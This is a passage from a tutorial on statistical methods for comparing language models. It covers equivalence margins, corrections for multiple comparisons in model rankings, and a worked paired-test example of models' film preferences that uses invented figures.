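Researchers should choose the margin before seeing the data, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can make it just wide enough to fit the result. In the earlier study, Kaplan fixed a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale in advance. The later study compares its bounds with 5 percentage points, a figure used in planning but not formally fixed beforehand. Reporting the bound reduces this problem because readers can apply their own margin.

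A difference can also be statistically significant and too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well 12 models solve puzzles in English and Korean, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. All 12 performed equivalently in the two languages, although a paired test found significant differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them. A 10-point margin would be far too wide for many preference experiments, where two models often differ by less.

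### Ranking many models

The 5% false-positive rate applies to a single comparison. Ten models make $10 \times 9/2 = 45$ comparisons. If all ten had the same preferences, an average of 2.25 comparisons would still be significant, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. (The often-used formula $1 - 0.95^{45}$ gives 90%, but it wrongly treats the comparisons as independent.)

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each p-value must be below 0.05/45, or 0.0011. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/45, the next against 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't below its threshold. Tukey's method is usually better still for comparing all pairs of equally variable models. With ten models, five runs each and a pooled $s$, it requires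 a gap of $2.1s$, compared with $1.3s$ for a single comparison chosen in advance.

Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published MMLU scores of nine models. After correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including a 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. By the usual formula, each of these three gaps is more than two standard errors, so they would have been significant without the correction. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and a paired test on the individual questions might have found more significant differences.

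Correcting for multiple comparisons also brings the AIME results closer to the conclusion that Hochlehnert and colleagues reached. They compared nine reinforcement-learning versions of a model with the original. If the significance level is divided by nine, STILL-3's gain on AIME'24 and FastCuRL's on AIME'25 are no longer significant, and only DeepScaleR has a significant gain on both.

### From raw spread to a verdict

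Consider a researcher who wants to know whether model A favours critically acclaimed films over commercial hits more than model B does. Each run uses 200 new pairs of films, a new wording and ten answers per pair, with the same pairs and wording for both models. The researcher decides in advance to use the paired test. These invented figures show how often each model chose the acclaimed film:

| Run | Model A | Model B | Difference |
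|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 55.0% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 57.0% | 57.5% | −0.5 |
| 3 | 60.0% | 54.5% | 5.5 |
| 4 | 54.0% | 52.5% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 65.0% | 58.0% | 7.0 |
| Average | 60.0% | 55.5% | 4.5 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so the threshold is $1.24 \times 3.9 = 4.9$ points. The gap of 4.5 points is below it. The researcher also can't claim that the models are within 5 points of each other, because the 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 8.2 points.

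As in the earlier film example, collecting more answers for the same pairs would not help much, because randomness in the answers adds a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points to each difference. The researcher also should not keep adding runs until the gap passes the significance test, because each extra test raises the false-positive rate. Testing after five runs and again after ten would raise it from 5% to about 8%.

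The researcher instead plans a new experiment with ten runs, which would have about 80% power to detect a true gap of 4 points if the standard deviation stayed at 3.9. In each run, model A answers all the questions a second time as a null test.

In the new experiment, the average gap is 3.9 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 3.6. The threshold is now $0.72 \times 3.6 = 2.6$ points, so the gap exceeds it, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.5 points. The two sets of answers from model A differ by an average of 0.3 points, well within the noise. The researcher can conclude that model A has the stronger taste for acclaimed films, at least for films and wordings like these and through the provider used. However, the p-value is about 0.008, so if the researcher had picked this gap from a ranking of ten models, it would not have passed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0011.
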